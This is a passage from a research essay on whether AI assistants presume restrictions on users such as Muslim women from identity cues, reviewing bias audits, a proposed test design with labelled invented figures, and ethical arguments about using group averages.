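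Khan and colleagues conclude that the models assumed the client shared the adviser's faith. A simpler explanation is that the models used religious language because a request for an email from a "Muslim financial advisor" suggests that the adviser's faith should show. The finding is more worrying for a company that uses AI to write to clients than for a user who asks for advice directly.

The study measured the wording of the emails, not whether the recommendations changed. In finance, wording and recommendations can be hard to separate. Islamic teaching restricts interest, and many Muslims choose products that avoid it, while others take out ordinary mortgages. If a Muslim user asks how to buy a house and a model describes only interest-free finance, it has presumed a restriction and left out some of her options. Describing ordinary mortgages too, and explaining how the two differ, would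 let her follow whichever rules she accepts.

Models can also encourage or discourage a religious choice. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask 20 models about switching between religions, atheism and agnosticism. Across 182 pairings, the models tended to support joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions and to be less supportive of leaving them. They were least favourable to atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The user stated both positions, so the models didn't have to guess them. The results show that the models encouraged some choices more than others, but not whether they presumed that a convert's family would object.

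### Muslim women's own questions

The closest evidence on Muslim women comes from questions that Muslims in the United States asked ChatGPT. Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 of these questions in *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*, along with ratings of the answers by the users and by four experts in Islamic scholarship.

One user wrote that she was Muslim and asked whether she could have an abortion without telling her husband. ChatGPT answered that Islam doesn't explicitly require her to tell him, and that abortion is permissible for any reason in the first 120 days. A model that presumed she was restricted might have told her to get his permission. The user liked the answer's gentle tone and its emphasis on making the decision herself. The experts objected that the 120-day rule belongs to one school of Islamic law, and that the answer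 left out the reproductive rights that Islamic law gives a husband.

Another user asked whether she had to wear hijab. ChatGPT stressed personal choice and suggested that scholars disagree. She found this comforting, but the experts considered it inaccurate because classical Islamic law treats hijab as an obligation.

In both cases, ChatGPT presented the user as having more freedom than the experts thought Islamic law allows, which is the opposite of presuming a restriction. But Alam and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how reassuring answers can contain mistakes, so the cases don't show how often ChatGPT answers this way. The users were also asking what their religion requires, so a model that explained a religious rule would be answering their question. It would be presuming a restriction only if it raised the rule when a Muslim woman had asked about something else, such as a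 job.

The ratings show that users can easily miss faults in an answer. On questions that involved distress or high personal stakes, users marked 26% of the answers as needing improvement, while a majority of the experts did so for 87%. The experts judged the quality of the religious guidance, not whether an answer covered every course of action.

Earlier research on religion focused mainly on violence. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, strongly associated the word "Muslim" with violence. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, tested a later version that OpenAI had trained to avoid toxic text. The word "Muslim" now led to few violent continuations, but common Muslim names led to significantly more. The names of Muslim celebrities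 known for something peaceful had a weaker effect, which suggests that information about a particular person can partly displace a stereotype.

These studies examine what models presume Muslims might do to others. They don't test whether models presume that other people might restrict what a Muslim woman can do. No published audit appears to have tested this by changing only the woman's religion in questions about study, work, travel or marriage and recording which options the model stops offering.

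### Where the association could come from

Models associate some groups with restrictions on women. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* tested this with debates between one expert who supported women's rights and another who defended restrictions on women. The model had to assign each role to one of five groups: Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians or Africans. In English, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Chat gave Arabs the restrictive role in 85.5% to 99.5% of debates, compared with 20% expected by chance. None gave it to Westerners. When Llama 3 wrote in Hindi, it gave Indians the restrictive role in 70.6% of debates.

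A forced choice exaggerates the strength of such an association. A model that associates a view only slightly more with Arabs than with Indians may still pick Arabs nearly every time. The request was also for a "stereotyped" group, so a model could name a stereotype that it wouldn't apply to a user. Even so, models from four companies showed much the same association.

News coverage is a plausible source of the association, if the stories in a model's training text mention Muslim women mostly as victims of oppression. Neither the debate study nor the audits of religion traced the association to news. To do that, researchers would need to count how often it appears in news text, then test whether training a model on more of that text strengthens the model's association.

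Other training text probably has the opposite effect. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models learned to favour independence because they were trained on English-language self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, and rated by people who mostly live in individualist societies. A single model could learn both habits, so that it encourages most users to decide for themselves but still presumes that a user called Fatima needs her father's consent. An average across ten countries might not reveal that presumption.

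## How can a test tell stereotyping from a fair response to real circumstances?

If an audit found that an assistant mentions the distant job less often to women called Fatima than to women called Emma, that difference alone wouldn't show that the assistant had made a mistake. Advice ought to change with a person's circumstances, and an assistant would be reckless to give the same reply to a woman whose father had threatened her and to one whose father had offered to pay for the move. A useful test has to separate changes based on facts about the user from changes based only on her name.

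Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. One of their examples is the military draft in the United States, which applies to men but not to women. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise such differences, and found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models do badly on such questions because they must both recognise that a difference matters and work out what follows from it, and may instead apply the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. Ten models did better when the researchers separated the two steps.

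Neither work tested advice to individual users, but both are relevant to how a developer would fix a gap between the replies Fatima and Emma get. Training the assistant to always give both women identical replies might also stop it from responding to a danger that Fatima had described. The draft is also an easier case than Fatima's, because the law defines who is subject to it, while no law or similar fact links the name Fatima to needing a father's consent.

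### Comparing an identity with the trait behind it

The best available design comes from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), an audit of advice to autistic users. The researchers collected 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable choices. In the introversion dilemma, coworkers invite the user for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to join them or politely decline. Six models then wrote variations, which gave 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

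The same six models answered every dilemma ten times in each of four conditions:

- the user said nothing about themselves;
- the user said they were autistic;
- the user claimed the stereotyped trait, for instance by saying they were introverted or shy;
- the user claimed the opposite trait, such as being outgoing.

The audit produced about 345,000 answers. With only the first two conditions, it could have shown that mentioning autism changes the advice, but not why. The other two show how the model responds when it is told that the user is introverted, so the researchers could check whether it treats autistic users the same way.

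They measured the size of each change with a relative gap. If a model recommends an option with frequency $P_1$ in one condition and $P_2$ in another, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{|P_1 - P_2|}{\max(P_1, P_2)}$$

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3%) when the user mentioned autism, and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user didn't. The relative gap, (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3 = 0.79, was the largest in the audit.

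The relative gap between two groups, meaning the difference divided by the larger percentage, depends on which of the two options one counts. When friends were choosing a film, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the user's old favourite in 95% of answers to autistic users and 64% of answers to users who said nothing about autism, a gap of 0.33. If one counts recommendations to try something new, the same answers give 5% and 36%, a gap of 0.86. The difference is 31 percentage points whichever option one counts.

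Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The clearest changes were towards caution. Most models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, stick with what they knew, avoid confrontations and stay home instead of going on a date.

### More than one stereotype at work

The raw counts in the paper's appendix allow a more direct comparison. The table shows how often each model advised declining the invitation. The last column is the increase caused by mentioning autism divided by the increase caused by claiming to be introverted.

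| Model | Nothing stated | Autistic | Introverted | Outgoing | Ratio of increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 13.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 76.8% | 54.2% | 19.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44.2% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 27.8% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.7% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6% | 84.1% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 4.2 |

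In five of the six models, saying "I am autistic" moved the advice further towards staying home than saying "I am introverted" did. If the models had only taken "autistic" to mean "introverted", the first statement should not have had a much larger effect than the second. The models must have associated something else with autism, perhaps that a noisy bar would be exhausting.

The dilemmas about confrontation tested the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout both recommended confrontation slightly more often to users who called themselves dangerous than to users who called themselves calm, but less often to users who said they were autistic. So they don't seem to have treated autistic users as dangerous, and may instead have treated them as vulnerable. Without the comparison between dangerous and calm users, nobody could have told these two explanations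 apart.

Wohn and colleagues also checked whether the trait and autism changed the advice most in the same dilemmas. On average the match was mostly weak, with correlations of 0.33 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for GPT-4o mini, 0.22 for Gemini, 0.10 for Claude, 0.02 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the change. That is probably right, but the correlations may be too low because each dilemma got only ten answers per condition. A recommendation rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 16 points, and noise that large lowers the measured correlations.

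The audit measured how advice changed after a user stated an identity. It can't show whether the models presumed a wish (this user would rather stay in) or a restriction (going out will be too hard on this user). It also concerns autism and models that are now old, so its percentages aren't evidence of how current models treat Muslim women, but the same method can be used to test that.

### Affirming or infantilizing

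Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States about the results. The participants disagreed about whether the cautious advice was bad. One was glad of it because she didn't want to be pushed into something that led to burnout. Another said that it keeps a person safe without helping them be themselves. When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and another thought the answer made some sense. Some participants found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

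One participant objected that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". That objection holds even if the statistic is correct and many autistic people like the advice.

Several participants also became more favourable after reading the model's reasons. One had assumed that the reasoning was condescending and was surprised that it was about the user's comfort. A test that asks users whether they are satisfied could therefore miss presumed restrictions, because a considerate explanation can make narrowed advice more acceptable even though the advice is just as narrow.

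Most participants said they would still mention their autism to an AI system. Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring such a disclosure entirely would be strange, since people rarely mention it unless they expect it to matter. The audit tested identities and traits separately, so it doesn't show which has more influence on a model's response when they conflict. No simulated user said, for example, "I am autistic, and I love parties." Such conflicts matter for Fatima, who writes that nobody would stop her.

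### Questions where identity should make no difference

A test can also avoid the difficulty by asking only questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real chatbot conversations with people who had reported their gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other details. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. A doctor checked that the right answer to each medical question was the same for everyone.

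Researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B and calculated two scores. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers to one group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as men. Bias measures whether those differences are in the same direction across all the questions on a subject. A model that favoured women on half the questions and men on the other half could be highly sensitive but show no bias.

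Both models were sensitive to ethnicity and gender in all five subjects, in some cases on more than half the questions. However, with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal subjects, Kearney and colleagues also selected the questions on which the models were least certain, where a small influence can most easily change the answer. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found in their negotiation audit.

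Some of the differences could still matter. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a government benefit, although eligibility doesn't depend on gender. A woman who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify has lost an option. But the study measured changes in factual answers and doesn't show that the models presumed anything about the women's lives.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this experiment with three other models and a second set of conversations. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was $342 on average and $883 at most. On the yes-or-no subjects, at most two answers in 50 changed. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

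The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the advice. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budget travel or looking for a job. The table shows the average difference between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma 3 12B.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
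| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added roughly $170 to $190, while changing the group added $25 at most. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary advice without assuming that the model guessed their age. Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, was poor at guessing users' traits from a single conversation. It did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven traits.

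These results don't fit neatly under either stereotyping or a fair response to circumstances. A model that suggests a lower salary because the user once asked about cheap hotels isn't applying a stereotype about a group, but it isn't responding fairly either, since a tight travel budget is no reason to ask an employer for less. An audit that compared only group averages could mistake this behavior for stereotyping. It would also miss most of the arbitrary variation, because that largely averages out within each group.

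### Different cues, different verdicts

Kearney and colleagues used one kind of identity cue, a past conversation. Tonneau and colleagues compared four: a first name stored as a memory, an earlier conversation, a label such as "User is a Black male", and a request written in African American Vernacular English. They expanded 501 of the same questions, on health, salaries and law, into 14.8 million prompts and tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

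The four cues often led to different conclusions about bias, which suggests that they didn't simply tell the model the user's race. The researchers divided the outcome for Black users by the outcome for White users, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.96 with one cue, which would suggest that the model disadvantages Black users, to 1.02 with another, which would suggest that it favours them. Such reversals occurred in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, and just as often for gender.

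An auditor using a single cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as getting the direction of the difference wrong, which is a little too strong, because their count also includes cases in which one cue showed no difference and most of the others did, or the reverse.

How the model's responses shifted depended more on the kind of cue than on the group. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue.

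Part of the reason is that models rarely infer race from some cues. When asked to guess users' race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, between 9% and 36% from a name (depending on the list of names) and 0.2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also change the prompt in other ways. An earlier conversation made it four to seven times as long, and dialect changed the wording of the request, so a model may be reacting to length or wording rather than race.

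All the ratios for race were between 0.92 and 1.08, so the differences that reversed were small. A large effect would be less likely to reverse from one cue to the next, but it could still appear with one cue and vanish with another, as a comparison by Weeber and colleagues suggests. They tested 24 combinations of task and trait for significant differences between groups. They found such differences in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), in nine when it was a real past conversation, and in 20 when it was a direct statement by the user. The results for direct statements are also the hardest to interpret, because the user may want the assistant to take her identity into account.

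### A test for presumed restrictions

Combining these designs can show whether a system is presuming a restriction or responding to a stated one. The test below is a new proposal rather than a published method, and its figures are invented.

The user always has the same two job offers and asks the same question. The test varies whether the message contains an identity cue, such as the name Fatima, and whether the user says anything about being free to move. It then measures the share of replies that omit the distant job.

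| What the message contains | Replies that omit the distant job |
|---|---|
| No cue, nothing about restrictions | 10% |
| Cue only | 28% |
| No cue, restriction stated ("my father forbids me to move") | 55% |
| No cue, freedom stated ("nobody would stop me from moving") | 10% |
| Cue and freedom stated | 22% |

The first row is a baseline, because models sometimes leave out an option for no particular reason. The cue raises the rate by 18 points, from 10% to 28%. A stated restriction raises it by 45 points, from 10% to 55%. The first ratio compares the two:

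$$\text{strength of the presumption} = \frac{28 - 10}{55 - 10} = \frac{18}{45} = 40\%$$

The name alone has 40% of the effect of stating that her father forbids the move. The last column of the table on invitations uses the same kind of ratio.

The second ratio measures what happens when she corrects the model. Among users who say they are free, the cue still raises the rate by 12 points, from 10% to 22%:

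$$\text{share that survives denial} = \frac{22 - 10}{28 - 10} = \frac{12}{18} = 67\%$$

Two thirds of the cue's effect remains after she says that nobody would stop her. Her results have to be compared with those of other users who say they are free, not with the original baseline, because saying so may change the advice for everyone. If users without the cue who said they were free had received only 4% of such replies, the cue would still have added 18 points after the denial, which would mean the denial had not reduced its effect.

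The rise to 28% shows only that the model presumes a restriction. The rise to 22% is stronger evidence of a fault because it shows over-attribution, since these users have said that they are free. Earlier experiments found that stereotyped topics could override a user's stated gender inside a model, so a model could realistically override a user's statement that they are free, but nobody has measured this.

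A small addition to the test could show whether the model presumed that users with the cue were restricted or that they didn't want to move. Some of these users could write "I'd love to move" instead of "nobody would stop me". If this removed more of the cue's effect, it would indicate that the model had presumed they didn't want to move, and if it removed less, that the model had presumed a restriction.

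### What would count as passing

The cue should make almost no difference to how often the system leaves out the distant job, either when the cue is given alone or when users also say they are free. Auditors should decide in advance how large a difference to allow, for example three percentage points. Whether group averages could ever justify a larger difference when the system has only the cue is a separate question, but a larger difference is much harder to justify that way once the user has said whether she is free.

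Meeting both conditions isn't enough. A system that dropped the distant job from 55% of replies to everyone would show no effect of the cue, so the baseline must also be low. A system that kept both jobs in every reply but ignored every threat would also pass, though its replies could endanger users. The auditors should therefore give each reply a second score for whether it addresses any restriction the user has stated. When Fatima writes that her father forbids the move, nearly every reply should address that, and most should still discuss the distant job.

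The first ratio can rise even when the cue does no more harm than before. As a system gets better at keeping the job in view for restricted users, the 55% should fall. If it fell to 28% and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise from 40% to 100%. Testers should therefore use the 18-point difference to decide whether there is a failure, and the ratio to help explain it.

Both ratios also require many replies to estimate. With 200 independent replies per condition, the 67% would have a margin of error of nearly 50 points either way, making it almost useless. With 1,000, the margin would be about 22 points. When about 10% of replies omit the job, an audit would need at least 770 replies per condition to show that a cue changes that rate by no more than three points, and more to show it reliably. That number is modest by the standards of the audits above, but replies to the same few dilemmas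 resemble one another, so an audit also needs enough different dilemmas.

### Which cues, and what kind of reply

The test should use several cues and report each one separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Fatima could sign her name, say that she is Muslim, or have asked earlier about fasting hours in Ramadan. Each cue needs its own comparison. The earlier question about Ramadan, for example, should be compared with one of similar length on another subject, so that auditors don't mistake the effect of a longer conversation for the effect of religion. Country of residence is different because it also indicates which laws apply, so a change in the reply may be correct.

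If only one cue has an effect, the result still helps the developer find the fault. A system that changes its advice when a user states her religion but not when she signs her name has a different fault from one that reacts to both, and averaging the results for the two cues would hide that difference.

The replies should be open-ended, because a forced choice, like the fixed ranking in the negotiation audit, can't show what a reply leaves out. Most audits that ask for a single number or a yes-or-no answer have the same limit. Participants also told Wohn and colleagues that the forced choice in their study felt unrealistic. Effects may be smaller in free text, though. Weeber and colleagues included one open-ended task, writing about political issues, and found a significant difference in only three of 18 combinations of cue and trait. With only one such task, they couldn't tell whether the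 format was the reason.

Open-ended replies are harder to score because a model may mention the distant job in one sentence and then spend five paragraphs on the other. Scorers should also record whether the reply compares the two jobs on pay and prospects, and whether it makes the move depend on someone's consent. For a question with no listed options, such as what to do after a degree, the auditors could compile a checklist of options from replies to prompts without a cue, then count how many of them each later reply includes.

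The human or model scoring the replies shouldn't know which condition each reply came from, because a judge can presume restrictions too. Removing names from the replies before scoring would help, but some replies would still reveal the cue, such as one that tells the user to consult an imam.

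## If restrictions are more common in some groups, why not rely on the averages?

If auditors demand that the name Fatima make almost no difference to the advice, a developer might reply that the name carries information. Restrictions are more common in some groups than in others. Until 2011, Saudi law required a woman to have a guardian's permission to take a job, and many employers continued to ask for it afterwards (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, *Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). In Britain, the government's Forced Marriage Unit considered 815 possible cases between September 2009 and February 2010, and 86% concerned female victims. Over 70% of the cases in which it gave advice from 2008 to 2010 involved families of Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Indian origin. Lord Wilson cites these figures in *R (on the application of Quila and another) v Secretary of State* (2011), a UK Supreme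 Court judgment about marriage visas.

A base rate, the share of a group to which something applies, is evidence. A system that ignores it still isn't neutral, because it falls back on the average for all users. Its reply will suit most users, who don't have a violent father, but the women in danger will be worse off. It would be careless, and few people would think it fair, for a doctor to take malaria no more seriously in a patient from a malarial region than in anyone else.

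### What an average says about one user

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that the system should narrow its advice. Suppose that a name like Fatima identifies a user's group correctly 80% of the time, and that 10% of the group's members and 2% of other people would face serious consequences if they moved (all these figures are invented). The chance that this user is restricted is then

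$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.084$$

or 8.4%. A system that narrowed its advice to every user with such a name would be wrong about roughly 92 in 100 of them.

If the group makes up a tenth of all users, the chance of a restriction is 2.8% for a user about whom the system has no information. The name triples that estimate, so the developer is right that it is evidence. But the chance is still only about one in twelve, and a reply that leaves out the distant job treats the restriction as a fact. Guessing identities more accurately would hardly help, because the chance would be only 10% even if it were certain that she belonged to the group.

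Other information can change the estimate much more. Suppose that 50% of free women would seek a job in another city, but only 20% of restricted women would, and that half of restricted users would write that their father forbids the move, while one in a thousand free users would write something that reads the same way. To update the estimate, the system converts it to odds and multiplies by the rate among restricted users divided by the rate among free users. For a woman seeking a job in another city, that gives $(0.084/0.916) \times (0.2/0.5) \approx 0.037$, or a chance of 3.5%.

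| What the system knows | Chance that she is restricted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| Her name | 8.4% |
| Her group, with certainty | 10% |
| Her name, and that she sought a job in another city | 3.5% |
| Her name, and that her father forbids the move | 98% |
| No name, but that her father forbids the move | 94% |

Fatima's original message already mentions the offer, so a system that reasoned properly from averages would estimate her chance of being restricted as only slightly higher than an unknown user's. Once she has mentioned her father, her name adds four points to an estimate that is already very high.

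An average is also useful only if it changes which reply is best. With the losses in the earlier example of 100 users, keeping both jobs and adding a warning is best at any risk from 2% to 8.4%, so Fatima and Emma should get the same reply. If only 0.5% of people outside the group were restricted, the warning might be worth adding for Fatima and not for Emma, but the average still wouldn't justify leaving a job out of Fatima's reply.

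### How a rare trait becomes a group's image

People don't usually do this calculation, and one theory of stereotypes explains why their guesses can be much too high. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that a trait represents a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group. They measure this with the ratio

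$$R(t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{group})}{P(t \mid \text{others})}$$

where $t$ is a trait. Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, just as in the United States as a whole. But the over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country, so people picture a Floridian as old.

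With the invented figures above, the ratio is 10/2 = 5 for "restricted" and 90/98, or about 0.92, for "unrestricted". Nine in ten members are unrestricted, but people come to picture the group as restricted because the restricted tenth distinguishes it.

Bordalo and colleagues offer several formulas for the size of the distortion. In one of them, the share of the group that people believe to have trait $t$ is

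$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{group})\, R(t)^{\theta}}{\sum_s P(s \mid \text{group})\, R(s)^{\theta}}$$

The sum runs over all possible traits $s$, and $\theta$ is the strength of the distortion. If $\theta$ is 0, beliefs are accurate. If it is 1, "restricted" gets a weight of 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and "unrestricted" gets 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83, so people believe that 38% of the group is restricted. The same formula lowers their estimate for everyone else from 2% to 0.4%. People therefore believe that the difference is about 37 percentage points, when it is really 8.

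An adviser with these beliefs would put the chance that a user called Fatima is restricted at about 30% instead of 8.4%. In the milder case of the earlier loss comparison, narrowing did less harm than ignoring the restriction only when this chance was above 20%, so the exaggeration alone could make narrowing look safer.

The image also depends on which group is used for comparison. If people compared the same group with one in which 20% were restricted, the ratio for "restricted" would fall to 0.5, and they would think of the first group as unusually free.

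Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by showing participants a group of everyday objects beside different comparison groups. Participants' beliefs about the first group shifted towards whatever set it apart from the comparison group, even though the first group stayed the same. In surveys, American voters similarly exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. The evidence on race and gender is more mixed, because many studies have found that people's beliefs about them are roughly accurate. So it would be wrong to assume that everyone overestimates how restricted Muslim women are.

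The theory is about human memory, and this work did not test language models. But a model could learn the exaggerated image from text people write, such as news coverage, even if its own calculations were correct.

Some beliefs about groups don't involve a number. Bian and Cimpian distinguish statistical beliefs from generic ones, such as "Muslims are terrorists", which people can accept even when they know that most Muslims are not terrorists. "Women in that community need permission" is also a generic statement, and it gives no percentage that anyone could check or use in a calculation.

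### Misjudging the neighbours

Using averages properly requires knowing them, and people can be badly wrong about their own neighbours' opinions. In October 2017, Bursztyn and colleagues invited 500 married men, aged 18 to 35, to a hotel in Riyadh in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the 29 others. They said anonymously, on their phones, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had said yes, with a gift card for the closest guess.

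Support was 87%, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated support in their own session. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the support. To check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers gave some of them a list of statements and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal an opinion on any one statement. Support measured this way was 80%.

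Correcting the misjudgment changed what some men did. The researchers showed a random half of the Riyadh men how the others in their session had really answered. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among those who had seen the true figures, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men and 6% of the others reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home. The share of wives working outside the home was 9.4% in the informed group and 7.4% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. These later figures rely on the husbands' reports and are missing about a quarter of the men.

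A man who would be happy for his wife to work may still say no because he wrongly believes the neighbours would disapprove. The restriction on her is real, but behaviour like his is a poor guide to opinion. In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who worked outside the home, and an adviser could easily conclude from that figure that nearly all husbands objected. An assistant that repeated this conclusion to a Saudi woman might reinforce the mistaken belief that keeps her at home.

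An accurate average can also widen people's options. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18% chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were. The average widened the women's options by correcting a belief about other people and leaving the decision to the women.

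A man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still not welcome his own wife's particular job. The Riyadh men were also young and had some college education, but older men seem largely supportive too. In an earlier national poll, 74% of Saudi men over 35 agreed. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation among both women and men, but found different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

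### What models know about local patterns

Language models might do better than the men of Riyadh, since their training text covers many countries. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' answers with those of 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Both were asked whether men or women most often perform each of 22 roles, such as doctor, cook or carer for the elderly.

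The five general-purpose models reproduced the local pattern well, with an average correlation of 0.81. But when the researchers asked for a film, podcast or other media about a person in one of these roles, the models' protagonists matched the survey less well and shifted towards men. The models' direct answers implied that about 16% of cooks are men, but 79% of the cooks they invented were men. The shift was largest in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, and small in English for the three countries outside the United States.

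A model can therefore answer well when asked about local averages but not use them when it writes something else, so a developer can't assume that its advice will follow them. Telling the models to match the country's real demographics didn't reliably help.

The survey is also a limited standard because it recorded what people on Facebook believe about their country, and the Saudi men show how wrong such beliefs can be. For the 12 occupations on the list, the American answers closely matched official labour statistics (a correlation of 0.95), but the Indian answers matched much less well (0.42), perhaps because official surveys undercount women in informal work. More importantly, Kazemi and colleagues measured associations between gender and roles, not restrictions. Even if the survey correctly shows that women do most of the cooking, it doesn't show how many would be punished for refusing.

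They also point out that someone has to decide which pattern a model should follow. A model that matched the local survey perfectly would reproduce habits that people there may be trying to change.

### Is it fair to use an accurate average?

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a member of a group by the group's average, rationally and without ill will. Even if a system has accurate figures, this practice can bring about the average it relies on. For example, if employers expect little from a group, its members have less reason to train, and the employers' expectation then looks correct.

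People who object to such judgments often ask to be treated as individuals. That is impossible if it means using only facts about the person and no generalisations. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of someone calling another person "sweetie". This looks like evidence about two particular people, but it suggests that they are a couple only because people usually reserve the word for a partner. Similarly, a father's threat is a reason to worry about Fatima because men who make threats sometimes carry them out. Liu and Liang also argue that purely statistical evidence can sometimes support a conclusion more strongly than evidence about the individual.

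Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that people must generalise, and bases the demand to treat people as individuals on respect for their autonomy. Eidelson's later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that such respect requires a decision-maker to give proper weight to what a person's self-defining choices reveal about her. Fatima made such a choice when she applied for a job in another city, and taking it into account lowers the estimate in the table above from 8.4% to 3.5%. A reply that ignores the job gives more weight to her name than to her decision to apply.

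This account fits her case well, but it helps less with a user who signs her name and asks an open question, such as what to do after a degree, because that user has not told the system about any choice it could overlook. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues more broadly that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for people as persons, including for their equality. It is doubtful that a language model can disrespect anyone. The charge better fits a developer who knows that a model gives narrower advice to women with Muslim names and releases it anyway.

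Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, goes further and argues that people can wrong others by what they believe, not only by what they do. The difficult case is the "supposedly rational racist", whose belief fits the evidence because an unjust society has produced that evidence. One of Basu's examples is believing, on the basis of someone's race, that they tip badly. In Basu's dissertation, *Beliefs That Wrong*, a character called Spencer objects, asking how he can wrong anyone by believing what the evidence supports.

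A system that concludes that Fatima is restricted can't use Spencer's defence, because the evidence supports a chance of at most 8.4%. Basu's argument is needed only against a system that holds the accurate estimate, and it is less convincing there. If merely estimating a raised risk wronged Fatima, an adviser could hardly prepare a warning for the women who need one. Someone who agrees with Basu could answer that the adviser should consider the danger for every user, and so doesn't need to single Fatima out. That answer works if it is practical to give everyone the warning.

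The moral arguments matter most where the averages are high. If 60% of the group's members were restricted, a user with the name would have about a 48% chance of being restricted. If the only choice were between narrowing and ignoring the restriction, narrowing would then do less harm on average. But just over half of the users with that name would still be free to move, and each of them could complain that the system had given her name more weight than her application.

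### A visa rule built on an average

The British government faced a similar choice when it tried to prevent forced marriages. From 27 November 2008, it refused a marriage visa unless both spouses were at least 21, up from 18. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible, said the purpose was to deter forced marriages, not to control immigration. The rule restricted all couples with a spouse under 21 because some of those people were victims of coercion, though it sorted couples by age rather than by religion or nationality.

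The government's main evidence was that reports of forced marriage peaked from the age of 18 and declined from 21. In 2005 to 2007, roughly 30% of the victims the Forced Marriage Unit supported were aged 18 to 20. But to judge the rule, one needs the share of young couples in which somebody was a victim, which can be very different from the share of victims who were young.

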